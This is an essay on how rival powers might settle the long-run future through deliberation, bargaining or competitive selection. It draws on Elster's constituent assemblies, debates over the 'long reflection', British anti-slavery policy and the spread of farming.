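# Competition among powerful actors and the long-run future: deliberation, bargaining and value drift

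## Three ways the long-run future could be decided

The values that guide civilisation in the distant future will depend partly on who holds power and how they deal with one another. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and rival states, companies and movements may continue to share power for centuries. They disagree about questions that could shape the long-run future, such as who may claim the resources of space or what kinds of minds people may create.

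In a multipolar world, several actors hold real power and none can overrule the others. The alternative is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that can prevent challenges to itself. A singleton could decide the long-run future alone. In a multipolar world, the rivals might reason together until they agree, or keep their separate aims and strike a deal. If they did neither, competition between them would produce a result that none of them wanted.

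In deliberation, participants settle a question by giving reasons that can change what they believe or want. In bargaining, they settle it by exchanging concessions, promises and threats while each side keeps its own aims. In selection, practices or values spread because those who hold them gain power, wealth or numbers, whether or not anyone wants the result.

We can seldom tell from the outcome alone which process produced it. Suppose that people stop farming animals for meat everywhere in the world. Governments may have banned it because arguments about animal suffering convinced them, which would be deliberation. They may have banned it in return for access to a rich neighbour's market, without changing their opinion of animals, which would be a bargain. Or the countries that kept livestock may have grown poorer than the rest and lost their influence, which could happen without anyone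 changing their mind. We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the outcome came about through reasons, through concessions or threats, or because the people who held the opposing view lost power.

### Arguing and bargaining in two assemblies

The political theorist Jon Elster distinguished deliberation from bargaining by studying two bodies that had to write basic rules for an indefinite future, the Federal Convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the constituent assembly that sat in Paris from 1789 to 1791. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, Elster (2005) separates arguing from bargaining by what a speaker claims. A speaker who argues claims validity, meaning that the facts are true, the norm is right and the speaker is sincere, while one who bargains claims credibility, since a threat or promise works only if the other side believes the speaker will carry it out. Wage talks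 involve both, because a union and an employer can bargain over pay but can only argue about next year's inflation, which is a question of fact.

Both assemblies argued and bargained, and the bargaining involved threats, which are not reasons to think one constitution better than another. In Philadelphia, states threatened to leave the Union if they did not get their way on particular points. The threat over slavery succeeded, but the threat over proportional representation in the Senate failed. In Paris, the king's troops threatened the assembly during the early debates and the city's crowds threatened it during the later ones, but only the crowds got results.

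The bargaining involved offers as well as threats. In August 1789 three leaders of the Paris assembly proposed a trade to Jean-Joseph Mounier, who led the moderates. They would accept an absolute royal veto and a second chamber if he agreed, among other things, that the king would lose the right to dissolve the assembly. Mounier refused, saying that he could not make concessions on a matter of principle. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* adds that later historians suspected Mounier thought he already had the votes, though he did not have them.

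Elster attributes much of the contrast between the assemblies to secrecy. The Philadelphia convention met behind closed doors, and James Madison later explained that delegates who had taken a stand in public would have felt bound to keep to it. Secrecy made persuasion easier. It also made hard bargaining easier, including the compromise between the slave states and the trading states, because delegates did not have to present every demand as a service to the public. The Paris assembly debated in public. Its speakers always appealed to the public interest, but many of them spoke and voted against their convictions because radical delegates insisted on roll calls, which let people circulate the names of opponents around the city. The assemblies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of secrecy, and Elster does not claim that the setting explains everything.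 But the comparison is a good reason not to infer deliberation from high-minded public speeches.

People often present their interests as principles. Large parties defend majority voting in the name of stable government, while small parties defend proportional voting in the name of fair representation. Elster gives the example of Yale University, which in the 1920s wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want an open quota. It adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York. Speakers can similarly present threats as warnings. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, a study of Italy's post-war constituent assembly, sets out Elster's distinction between a threat, which concerns what the speaker will do, and a warning, which concerns what will happen whatever the speaker does. Gunning Bedford told the Philadelphia convention that if the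 large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. He said he did not mean to cause alarm and was only describing a natural consequence.

Elster argues that deliberation can't all be disguised bargaining, because nobody would gain by appealing to the public interest if nobody cared about it. But such appeals could work even if nobody were impartial, as long as people believed that some were. Better evidence comes from people who act against their own advantage. After the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the electoral law for the new constituent assembly. Majority voting would have let their own movement sweep the election, and Havel favoured it on other grounds, but they chose proportional voting so that every political tendency, including the Communists, would have seats.

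Appealing to a principle can change the result of a negotiation even when the appeal is insincere. If the rich ask for a tax cut for all the rich and only the rich, and say that everyone will benefit in the end, listeners grow suspicious because the argument fits the interests of the rich too neatly. A more convincing proposal has to give something to poorer people as well. Elster calls this the civilising force of hypocrisy. Negotiators can therefore agree to fairer terms than they wanted, even though none of them has changed their aims.

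The distinction also divides theories of politics. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, describes theories in which politics seeks the best compromise between private interests that stay opposed throughout, and contrasts them with views that reject this picture. If the compromise theories are right about powerful actors, the best anyone can hope for in a multipolar world is a good bargain.

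### Futures that nobody chooses

Selection can shape the future without anyone meeting or voting, as the delegates in Philadelphia and Paris did. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which rivalry pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His main historical example is the spread of farming.

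For Assadi, a future is evolutionary if the world ends up persistently and significantly different from the one the dominant actors would have brought about if they could have chosen before the competition began. A future can therefore include competition without being evolutionary. Firms compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules that somebody set up for a purpose, and a society might keep such contests forever because it likes what they produce.

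The word "before" is important. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that approval afterwards does not count, because whoever lives in the resulting world will probably think it reasonable. For example, digital workers whom competition had shaped over many generations to love only work might wholeheartedly endorse their world, even though nobody chose it. Such a future is not bad by definition, since an outcome that nobody chose could still turn out well by luck.

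Compromise is harder to classify. Suppose one power wants the resources of space to go to the largest possible population, another wants most of them left untouched, and they agree to divide space between them. Assadi counts this outcome as chosen, even though neither power would have picked it alone, provided that it lies within the dominant actors' bargaining range, meaning the set of outcomes that every party prefers to having no agreement. His question, whether humanity will choose its future, has two answers, but there are three ways the future could be settled, because "chosen" covers both a shared conclusion and a deal between parties who still disagree.

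This ruling sets a low bar for choice because the bargaining range belongs to the dominant actors. A treaty that two great powers force on everyone else would count as humanity choosing its future. Assadi also leaves open whether people could ever foresee where their decisions lead over enormous spans of time, which they would have to do to choose a future in any full sense.

Three further terms describe what can happen to values over such spans. Value drift is a change, for better or worse, in the values that guide a society, without a decision to change them. Value erosion, a term from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is a large and permanent loss of the future's potential value through competition. An evolutionary future would be value erosion only if it fell far short of what was possible, and Assadi leaves open whether it would. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change certain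 values or institutions for a very long time. It could result from a binding treaty, a sincere consensus, or a competitive order that no participant can leave without unacceptable loss.

### Racing when everyone would rather not

Capable actors can foresee an unwanted result and still produce it. The usual explanation is a collective action problem, in which an action benefits the one who takes it while others bear some of the harm. Suppose two powers, A and B, can each either show restraint or race ahead with an advantageous but dangerous practice. The numbers below are only illustrative, and higher numbers are better for the power concerned.

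| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Neither power has made a mistake, and better information about the other's plans would not help.

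A bargain could help, since both powers prefer a payoff of 3 to 2 and mutual restraint therefore lies within their bargaining range. But promising restraint doesn't change the payoffs, so if B holds back, A still gains by breaking its word. This commitment problem prevents many rivals from making a deal that both want.

Deliberation would instead change what the powers want. Suppose argument leads both to care about the total payoff rather than their own share. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 to each, a race by only one of them is worth 5, and a mutual race is worth 4. Restraint is the better choice whether the other power holds back (6 against 5) or races (5 against 4), so it needs no enforcement. Assadi makes the general point that a group whose members all share one goal cannot have a collective action problem in the strict sense, though its members may still fail to share information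 or divide up the work.

Argument has to persuade both powers, however. If it persuades only A, A restrains itself, B races, and A scores 1 to B's 4. When those scores stand for wealth or military strength, A's values lose influence *because* A acted on them. After enough rounds of this selection, the only influential powers left may be those that never had such scruples. This effect depends on repeated play, since a single round leaves both rivals with their aims intact. Repetition can also encourage restraint, because a power that expects to meet its rival again has something to lose by cheating. The table therefore shows why restraint is difficult, but does not prove it impossible.

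### The Mormon Church and polygamy

Real changes in values are harder to classify. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, gives an example. Polygamy was a defining, religiously endorsed practice of the Mormon Church until the US federal government put the Church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy, and it did. Most Mormons today disapprove of the practice.

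On its face this was a change for a reason, since a revelation is a claim to validity, and for a believer the strongest possible one. Damele quotes two signs, neither infallible, that Elster would use to tell a real change of mind from opportunism. People may disown their earlier view and try to repair what they did under it, or they may accept an argument that runs against their interest. The revelation of 1890 fails the second test badly, because it was exactly in the Church's interest. Forethought describes its timing with the word "conveniently". Woodruff may still have been sincere. Elster cites Tocqueville's observation that political parties act without conviction less often than people suppose, because they are good at acquiring the convictions that suit them at the moment.

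The Church's decision of 1890 looks most like bargaining under threat, with a principle supplied to justify the concession. It resembles selection in that the Church faced a far stronger rival and stood to lose power if it held out, much like a state that refuses to adopt a winning weapon. But the federal government wanted this particular result and could ease the pressure once it got it. Under selection, nobody designed the pressure or can lift it in exchange for a concession.

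That verdict applies to the Church's conduct in 1890. It does not explain why Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, because a threat that stops people from practising it cannot alone make their great-grandchildren think it wrong. Forethought uses the case to illustrate how pressure to conform outwardly often changes beliefs eventually. Its brief account does not establish how that happened here; later members may have heard good arguments, or may have grown up in a church where the practice was forbidden. If the second explanation is right, the change in belief was value drift that began with a bargain. A deal between rivals over the long-run future might likewise start as a concession that one side resents and end as something its descendants sincerely believe.

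## Whether powerful actors would deliberate: the long reflection and its premises

The Mormon Church changed its rule on polygamy because a much stronger government left it no good alternative. Some philosophers hope that humanity can instead settle its largest questions through a "long reflection", a very long period of thought before anyone takes an irreversible step. This would require the cooperation, or at least the patience, of every actor powerful enough to disrupt it.

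William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, described the long reflection in two 2018 interviews, quoted at length in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). In his account, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling other star systems or committing civilisation to one direction. MacAskill compares the wait with the time a person takes to choose a career. If our descendants may live for billions of years, tens of thousands of years of thought is equivalent to a few minutes. Artificial intelligence could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgments to people, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a powerful AI system to work out what is right and then do it.

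Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the long reflection part of a larger plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020). According to *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, Ord wants humanity to reach a state in which the risk of destroying its own future is low and stays low, then to reflect, and only then to try to achieve its potential. Ordinary life would continue during the reflection. Ord suggests the Renaissance as an example, because its intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. People could act boldly before they finished reflecting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might be irreversible.

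The proposed lengths vary enormously. Ord's book suggests centuries or more, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Research Agenda* (2019), by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, suggests "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years in one interview and perhaps a million in the other, and later wrote of "many centuries" in *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in the critical essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*). In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai wrote of thousands or millions of years, and thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred. Ord has since written, in comments on Dai's 2026 post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, that thousands of years would be ideal, and calculated that humanity could wait millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of its future.

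Waiting keeps options open, so someone who faces an irreversible decision and will soon learn something relevant to it often does better to wait. But the Global Priorities Institute points out that the people who eventually decide may not share the values of those who waited. A government that gives up the chance to shape the settlement of space leaves the choice to successors it cannot control, and perhaps to its rivals' successors.

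When an interviewer asked Ord whether the long reflection would end up looking like ordinary politics, he said it would have to meet a much higher standard. He wanted a conclusion that people would still accept in a thousand years, not a battle whose outcome depends on the current balance of power. In the terms used here, Ord wants deliberation rather than a bargain. MacAskill is less strict. He said in 2018 that if some disagreements proved impossible to resolve, different parts of civilisation could pursue different values.

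Deliberation on this scale can decide the future only if four premises hold. First, rivals must be able to wait without losing too much. Second, their reflection must lead them to the same view, or to views close enough for them to act together. Third, the people with power must act on that view. Fourth, nobody may take an irreversible step before the thinking is done. Even someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole plan only about a 24% chance.

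### Whether rivals can afford to wait

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues against the proposal on the grounds that people's many small local choices tend to move together, and within a few decades add up to social changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing a nuclear war requires governments to stop a few exceptional events, but preventing irreversible change for centuries would require someone to supervise ordinary life everywhere. Hanson thinks coordination this strong would amount to world government.

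He also doubts that such a regime would ever end. People would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could block that indefinitely, causing the lock-in that the regime was set up to avoid.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at incentives. A reflection lasting ten thousand years would span about 500 generations, and each would have to give up possible gains for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. A group has a selfish reason to leave early if it expects to gain more from being the first to explore the galaxy than from more careful thought. Other groups can see this, and the more they expect someone to leave, the less they gain by staying. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions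 could hold everyone back.

This is the race from the earlier table of payoffs, with "restraint" now meaning another year of waiting. But Stocker goes too far when he infers that everyone would know the reflection had zero chance of being completed. That follows only if a power gains by leaving even when all the others stay. A power might prefer waiting together to a race it expected to win, because the winner could make a terrible mistake or provoke a war on the way. The powers could then keep waiting for as long as each trusted the others to wait.

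The length of the wait matters greatly to that trust. For the reflection to have an even chance of lasting a century, the risk that someone breaks it could be no more than about 0.7% a year. For 10,000 years, the risk would have to stay below about 0.007% a year, or one in 14,000. Ord's calculation that humanity could wait for millions of years doesn't help here, because it measures the loss to humanity as a whole, whereas states worry that a rival will move first.

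Ord replies that critics such as Hanson attack a straw man. He writes in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning every new technology until someone proves it safe. They would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) or spreading humanity through the galaxy. MichaelA similarly says that people could keep doing minor things and things they were already confident were good.

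The narrower proposal answers much of Hanson's complaint about a frozen society. Inspectors would watch a short list of projects, which is closer to arms control than to supervising daily life. But it does less to answer Stocker, because the projects on the list are the ones that would most reward the first mover. It also doesn't restrict small choices, which add up. Values could drift a long way in a thousand years even if everyone followed the rules, and the people who finally decided might hold views that had spread through competition without any argument to support them.

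MichaelA says nobody has a detailed plan for stopping one actor from breaking the reflection, but suggests that humanity would need some such ability to survive the dangers that come before it. A world that got that far would probably be better at restraining its members than ours is. This is a fair reason to think a long reflection could last once it had begun, but it doesn't make it more likely that one will begin.

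A much shorter reflection would ease the problem. Stocker considers whether computers could do the thinking, using an estimate that all human thought in history amounts to about 10³⁶ operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. At that rate, the computer would repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second. But somebody would have to build it first, and rivals could race or make irreversible mistakes in the meantime. The estimate also assumes that philosophy is computation and that more hardware would speed it up.

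Waiting might even make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people suffer for their false beliefs in commerce and war, and that without such pressures, more ideas would spread because they are flattering or because believers punish dissent. More persuasively, it argues that most people can become better off together in a growing economy, but in a stagnant one they gain mainly at each other's expense and use moral language to fight for larger shares. The essay acknowledges that the long reflection may not require an end to growth, though a ban on settling other star systems would presumably limit resources eventually.

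MacAskill's book offers a version of the long reflection for a world of many powers. He wants cultures to stay diverse and people to move fairly freely between them, since migration is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. He also wants to stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly through international limits on a country's population. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that these aims conflict. A country that attracted enough migrants to reach the limit would have to turn others away, and their choices would no longer be evidence of which societies are better. Someone would also have to enforce the limit against countries that were already powerful.

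### Whether they would reach the same view

In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they did not, he would begin to doubt that a correct view existed. By 2025 he was less hopeful. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues against expecting most people with power to converge on the correct view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions. They would need to be motivated to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that something else was better lacks this motivation.

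One argument for optimism is that people already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreeing on them is weak evidence that people share ultimate aims. A hedonist, who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experience, and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both support a cure for a disease. So far they have not had to choose between their views, but with far better technology the hedonist might aim for a uniform state of bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the other would see little value in that.

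People also have practical reasons to profess the same morals as their neighbours, as the Mormons did, and they have done little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two walkers who leave the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Present agreement is therefore weak evidence of agreement in the distant future. People may still converge, as walkers who can see the same landmark may reach it from different sides, but it is disputed whether morality has anything similar to guide them.

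Past moral progress seems to offer better evidence, but it may not have come from deliberation. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to slavery, democracy and the position of women have changed in many countries in ways that most people now approve of. If education and wisdom drove the change, more of both might bring more progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill list other explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries won wars, and a German victory in the Second World War might have left the world with more authoritarian values. Liberal societies may do better in an industrial economy, an advantage that would stop mattering once human labour lost its economic value. Or countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. The first two explanations are forms of selection and the last is close to bargaining, and none of them requires people to have heard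 better arguments.

We also judge the trend by values we hold because of it. By other standards, the record is more mixed. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they slaughtered over 70 billion land animals. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, might regard the shift to small families as an enormous loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

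Even if past moral progress was real, what caused it may not help with the questions that remain. Groups that suffered discrimination won much of that progress for themselves by persuading, protesting and going on strike. Chickens cannot campaign for themselves, people who do not exist yet cannot complain that nobody created them, and engineers might design digital minds that enjoy servitude and so never object to it. This objection is more damaging than doubts about whether modern values are better, because it gives a reason why progress might stop even if they are.

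Ord reads the same history more hopefully. He expects humanity to find its way if it avoids the traps and has enough time, because it made progress over the last three thousand years while only a few scattered people were free to think about such things. Dai is less confident and doubts that lack of time is the main problem. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad, care more about status than they admit, and fall easily for flattery and plausible arguments. Dai's hope also rests on past progress, which he calls mysterious. But if the causes of that progress are unknown, it is hard to say which conditions a long reflection must preserve.

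Superintelligent advisers could remove some of these obstacles by correcting factual errors and pointing out mistakes that people would recognise once they saw them. If most moral disagreement comes from such errors, much of it would disappear. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with different starting points, and different ideas of how to reflect, could still reach very different views without making any mistake. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that the order of study might matter, because each thing people learn affects how they understand the next. Advisers would also take instructions. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and few ask whether the outlook itself is wrong.

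Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. Suppose moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Careful inquirers might then discover the same facts. But those facts would have no special connection to what people already want, and the correct view would probably seem strange or even alien. On one account of moral belief, nobody can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. People who suspected that the truth would require large sacrifices might then prefer not to learn it, as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On the rival account, people can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, so they could accept the truth and do nothing about it.

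If there are no such facts, and what is right for each person depends on what that person would want after ideal reflection, then morality is much closer to what people already care about, but they have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became hedonists would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences have most of it and what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how far to trust their first intuitions and how much they are willing to change. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for different people to settle all these questions the same way.

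The dilemma weakens the case for perfect agreement more than the case for useful agreement. It relies on the earlier claim that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, so that a future that is ideal under one moral view would have little of the value possible under a slightly different one. If that claim is wrong, people could disagree about the nature of pleasure and still agree on a future that they all thought very good. Rivals can also settle particular questions without a complete theory of value. Governments could agree that nobody should create minds that suffer, for example, even if they never agreed on what makes a life go best.

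Stocker doubts that even unlimited reflection would produce a single answer. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that several ways of life can each be worth choosing and still exclude one another. Athens had broad citizenship and wide participation in politics, Sparta had kings and compulsory military service, and no city could have had the virtues of both. If Berlin was right, honest inquirers might agree that there are several good futures and still have to divide the universe. MacAskill mentioned in 2018 that people could split it into equal shares and trade, which is a form of bargaining, but he worried that many people might then miss the correct answer, if there is one.

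### Whether the powerful would act on the result

Growing wealth might make powerful people more generous. Most people care mainly about themselves and a little about others, but each extra dollar they spend on themselves soon adds little pleasure, while saving a second life is worth about as much as saving the first. Suppose a person gets satisfaction of *a* ln(*c*) from spending *c* on themselves and *bg* from spending *g* on improving the world. The next dollar adds *a*/*c* if they spend it on themselves and *b* if they give it away. They do best by spending on themselves until the two are equal, at *c* = *a*/*b*, and giving away the rest. If *a*/*b* is $10 million, someone with $10 million gives nothing and someone with $1 billion gives 99%. Weaker altruism raises the threshold, but people a billion times richer than we are would pass almost any threshold.

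Forethought accepts part of this argument. If people decide deliberately how to use the resources of space, most of those resources will probably go to whichever desires are slowest to be satisfied. But such desires can be selfish. Someone might want each additional thousand years of bliss as much as the previous thousand, or collect galaxies as others collect paintings, or want a larger monument than a rival has. The desire to outdo a rival may never be satisfied, because the rival can always build a bigger monument.

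Moorhouse and MacAskill use billionaires as a rough test of whether far greater wealth would raise the share that people spend on others. They put total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion and assume a real return of 5%, which gives $800 billion a year. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that far greater wealth would not raise the share much.

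The figure counts against any claim that a few billion dollars are enough to make altruism take over. But the other 94% may not all go on selfish pleasures, since billionaires reinvest much of their income and some intend to give it away later. The figure also includes every gift, even those made to put the donor's name on a concert hall, so it may overstate how much donors want to do the most good. And because it compares different people at one time, we can't infer from it how the same person would behave with a million times the money.

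States are the more important case, and at least one has paid heavily for a moral cause. Parliament banned the slave trade in British ships in 1807, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trading. When the campaign began, Britain dominated the trade and its Caribbean colonies depended on slave labour. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year and that more than 5,000 Britons died in it. The cost estimate includes commercial losses as well as naval patrols, so it depends on what British commerce would have earned without the campaign, which nobody can observe directly.

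Some historians explain the policy by economic interest. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the Caribbean plantations were already in decline and that Britain's industrial economy had less use for them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament acted against it. Economic interest better explains the later effort to enforce the ban on foreigners. Once Britain had given up the trade, its planters had to compete with growers in Cuba and Brazil who could still buy captives from Africa, so they too had a reason to support enforcement. But that disadvantage resulted from Britain's original decision, so the wish to escape it cannot explain why Britain made that decision.

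Moral conviction therefore seems to have mattered, though not in the way that the long reflection requires. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to evangelical Anglicans and Protestant Dissenters, whose support was valuable in a closely divided Parliament. Many of them wanted to cleanse their own country of sin more than to serve humanity at large. This committed minority had reached its view by reflection and prayer, and it prevailed partly by political bargaining. Abroad, Britain relied heavily on money and force. It paid Spain £400,000 under a treaty of 1817, and in 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships. No other navy was close to matching Britain's, so it could act on its convictions without risking its position, whereas a state with close rivals might have had to choose between the two.

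Governments sometimes argue with each other in earnest, as the political scientist Thomas Risse contends in *"Let's Argue!"* (2000), drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Negotiators who argue in this way are ready to change their minds if they hear a better reason. Risse expects this more often when they are unsure of their own interests and share some standards. One of his examples is the diplomacy over German unification in 1990. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at first opposed NATO membership for a united Germany, and later accepted that the Germans had the right to choose their own alliance, a principle the Soviet Union had already endorsed. But Gorbachev was also bargaining from a weak position, and West Germany offered the Soviet Union a great deal of money, so it is unclear from this case how much the arguments themselves changed his position.

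Risse's work on human rights describes a slower process. A government accused of abuses may deny them at first, then make small concessions to quiet its critics. Once it has accepted the standard in public, it ends up arguing about whether it has met it, and the argument can become sincere. This is close to what Elster calls the civilising force of hypocrisy, except that the speakers' aims eventually change too. The process depends on a standard that governments already profess, and rivals who disagreed about whether to fill space with people or leave it empty would have no such standard.

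### Whether something irreversible would happen first

The plan puts safety before reflection, but reaching safety may involve making the choices that people were supposed to reflect on first. Stocker gives nuclear war as an example. Eliminating the danger might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either could shape the future permanently. MacAskill hopes that the people who reflect will perhaps have enhanced their own intelligence, but they would then have already decided whether humans should alter themselves in this way, which is one of the main questions they would have to consider.

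The people taking part in the long reflection might also find it hard to condemn the actions that made it possible. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. Stocker imagines humanity reaching safety only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, and asks whether philosophers who owed their security to this would judge it fairly. The objection applies even if moral truth exists, because it concerns the motives of the people looking for it.

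Ord's book addresses part of the problem by proposing that humanity minimize lock-in. Some options, such as deliberate extinction, would close off nearly all the others, so it may make sense to restrict them. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord suggests delaying such choices or requiring a large supermajority for them, much as constitutions allow amendments but make them difficult. These restrictions would be a small amount of lock-in that prevents a larger amount. But a constitution works because institutions inside the country enforce it, and rival states would need another way to bind themselves.

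Ord and Dai disagree about the order of events. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has largely corrected its own flaws, since in the early stages people might talk themselves into a mistaken view they could never escape, or stop too soon out of overconfidence. Ord would deal with current dangers and build good defences before reflecting. He expects most traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, but he concedes that removing every trap first is a simplification. Both want the reflection to come before superintelligence, so the companies and states that could build it would have to forgo, for centuries at least, the technology that might give one of them a decisive lead.

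Leaving the hard moral questions to a later generation's long reflection has a further weakness, because it does not help worlds where compassionate people never gain control. The researcher Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA also quotes, expects most future suffering to come from such worlds, where things passed a point of no return unexpectedly. He observes that a future in the hands of careful and open-minded altruists is already one of the safest.

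Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several ways of passing such a point. Ideas might spread because they are catchy and then discourage people from questioning them. The people in charge at a critical moment might find that earlier decisions had already ruled out the best futures. Or humanity might enter an evolutionary future, which Forethought notes could happen even if nearly everyone were motivated by the same moral view.

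## How competition can change values without anyone choosing

Farming may be the largest change in human life that nobody decided on. For most of our species' history, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farming societies could support more people, and when growing populations fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. According to Assadi, the foragers could then move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

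Early farmers had more malnutrition and disease than foragers. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. A band of foragers that foresaw the whole process could not have stopped it, since its neighbours would have kept farming and multiplying, and Stone Age people had no way to make a continent-wide agreement.

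We don't know what the foragers would have chosen if they could. Assadi says only that most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life. Some families may have taken up farming gladly because stored grain got them through the winter. But a family that planted a field was deciding how to eat next year, not whether anyone's descendants could still live by hunting.

### Practices, actors and preferences

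Competition can change what a society values in three ways. A practice can spread because people copy it or must adopt it to keep up. One kind of actor can replace another. Or people can come to want what competition rewards.

Ancient DNA suggests that farming spread both by adoption and by replacement. Lazaridis and colleagues (2016), in *Genomic Insights into the Origin of Farming in the Ancient Near East*, found that the first farmers of the southern Levant and of the Zagros mountains in Iran descended from local hunter-gatherers, so foragers there had adopted farming. But in Europe, farming arrived with people related to the early farmers of Anatolia. There is no comparable evidence of what early farmers wanted, though people who grew up with fields and herds may well have valued property and large families more than their foraging ancestors did.

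A change in practices is easier to reverse than a change in preferences. Governments that dislike paying for large armies often shrink them when a war ends. But if people have come to love what competition forced on their ancestors, they won't want to go back when the pressure is gone. Assadi points out that people who later gained the power to choose their future would choose it with values that competition had already altered.

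His example is a world where digital minds, which are computer programs, do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Anyone who could copy and modify these minds would make more of those that worked best. The minds that worked best might concentrate better, enjoy their work more, or be more afraid of doing it badly. A mind that loves its work and a mind that dreads failure could produce the same output. Competition would then favour neither, although the difference would matter enormously to the minds themselves.

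Selection of this kind doesn't need genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, their successors resemble them, and some kinds leave more successors than others. Companies, religions and computer programs can all meet them.

### How small advantages add up

Suppose the followers of one value system hold a share *x* of the world's resources, and their holdings grow faster than everyone else's by a rate *d*. Their odds against the rest, meaning their holdings divided by everyone else's, then grow exponentially:

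*x*(*t*) / (1 − *x*(*t*)) = [*x*(0) / (1 − *x*(0))] · e^(*dt*)

Growth shared by all groups cancels out, so changes in a group's share of resources depend only on the difference in growth rates, *d*. A group that starts with 1% of resources has 1/99 as much as everyone else combined. It reaches half when e^(*dt*) equals 99, which takes ln(99)/*d*, or about 4.6/*d*, years. Going from half to 99% takes just as long.

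| Growth advantage, in percentage points a year | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9,190 | 18,380 |
| 0.5 | 919 | 1,838 |
| 5 | 92 | 184 |

The starting share matters less than one might expect. With an advantage of half a percentage point a year, a group that begins with 0.1% instead of 1% needs only about 460 more years to reach half. A group with an advantage of a twentieth of a point, which people might never notice, would still grow from 1% to half within the 10,000 years that MacAskill once proposed for the long reflection.

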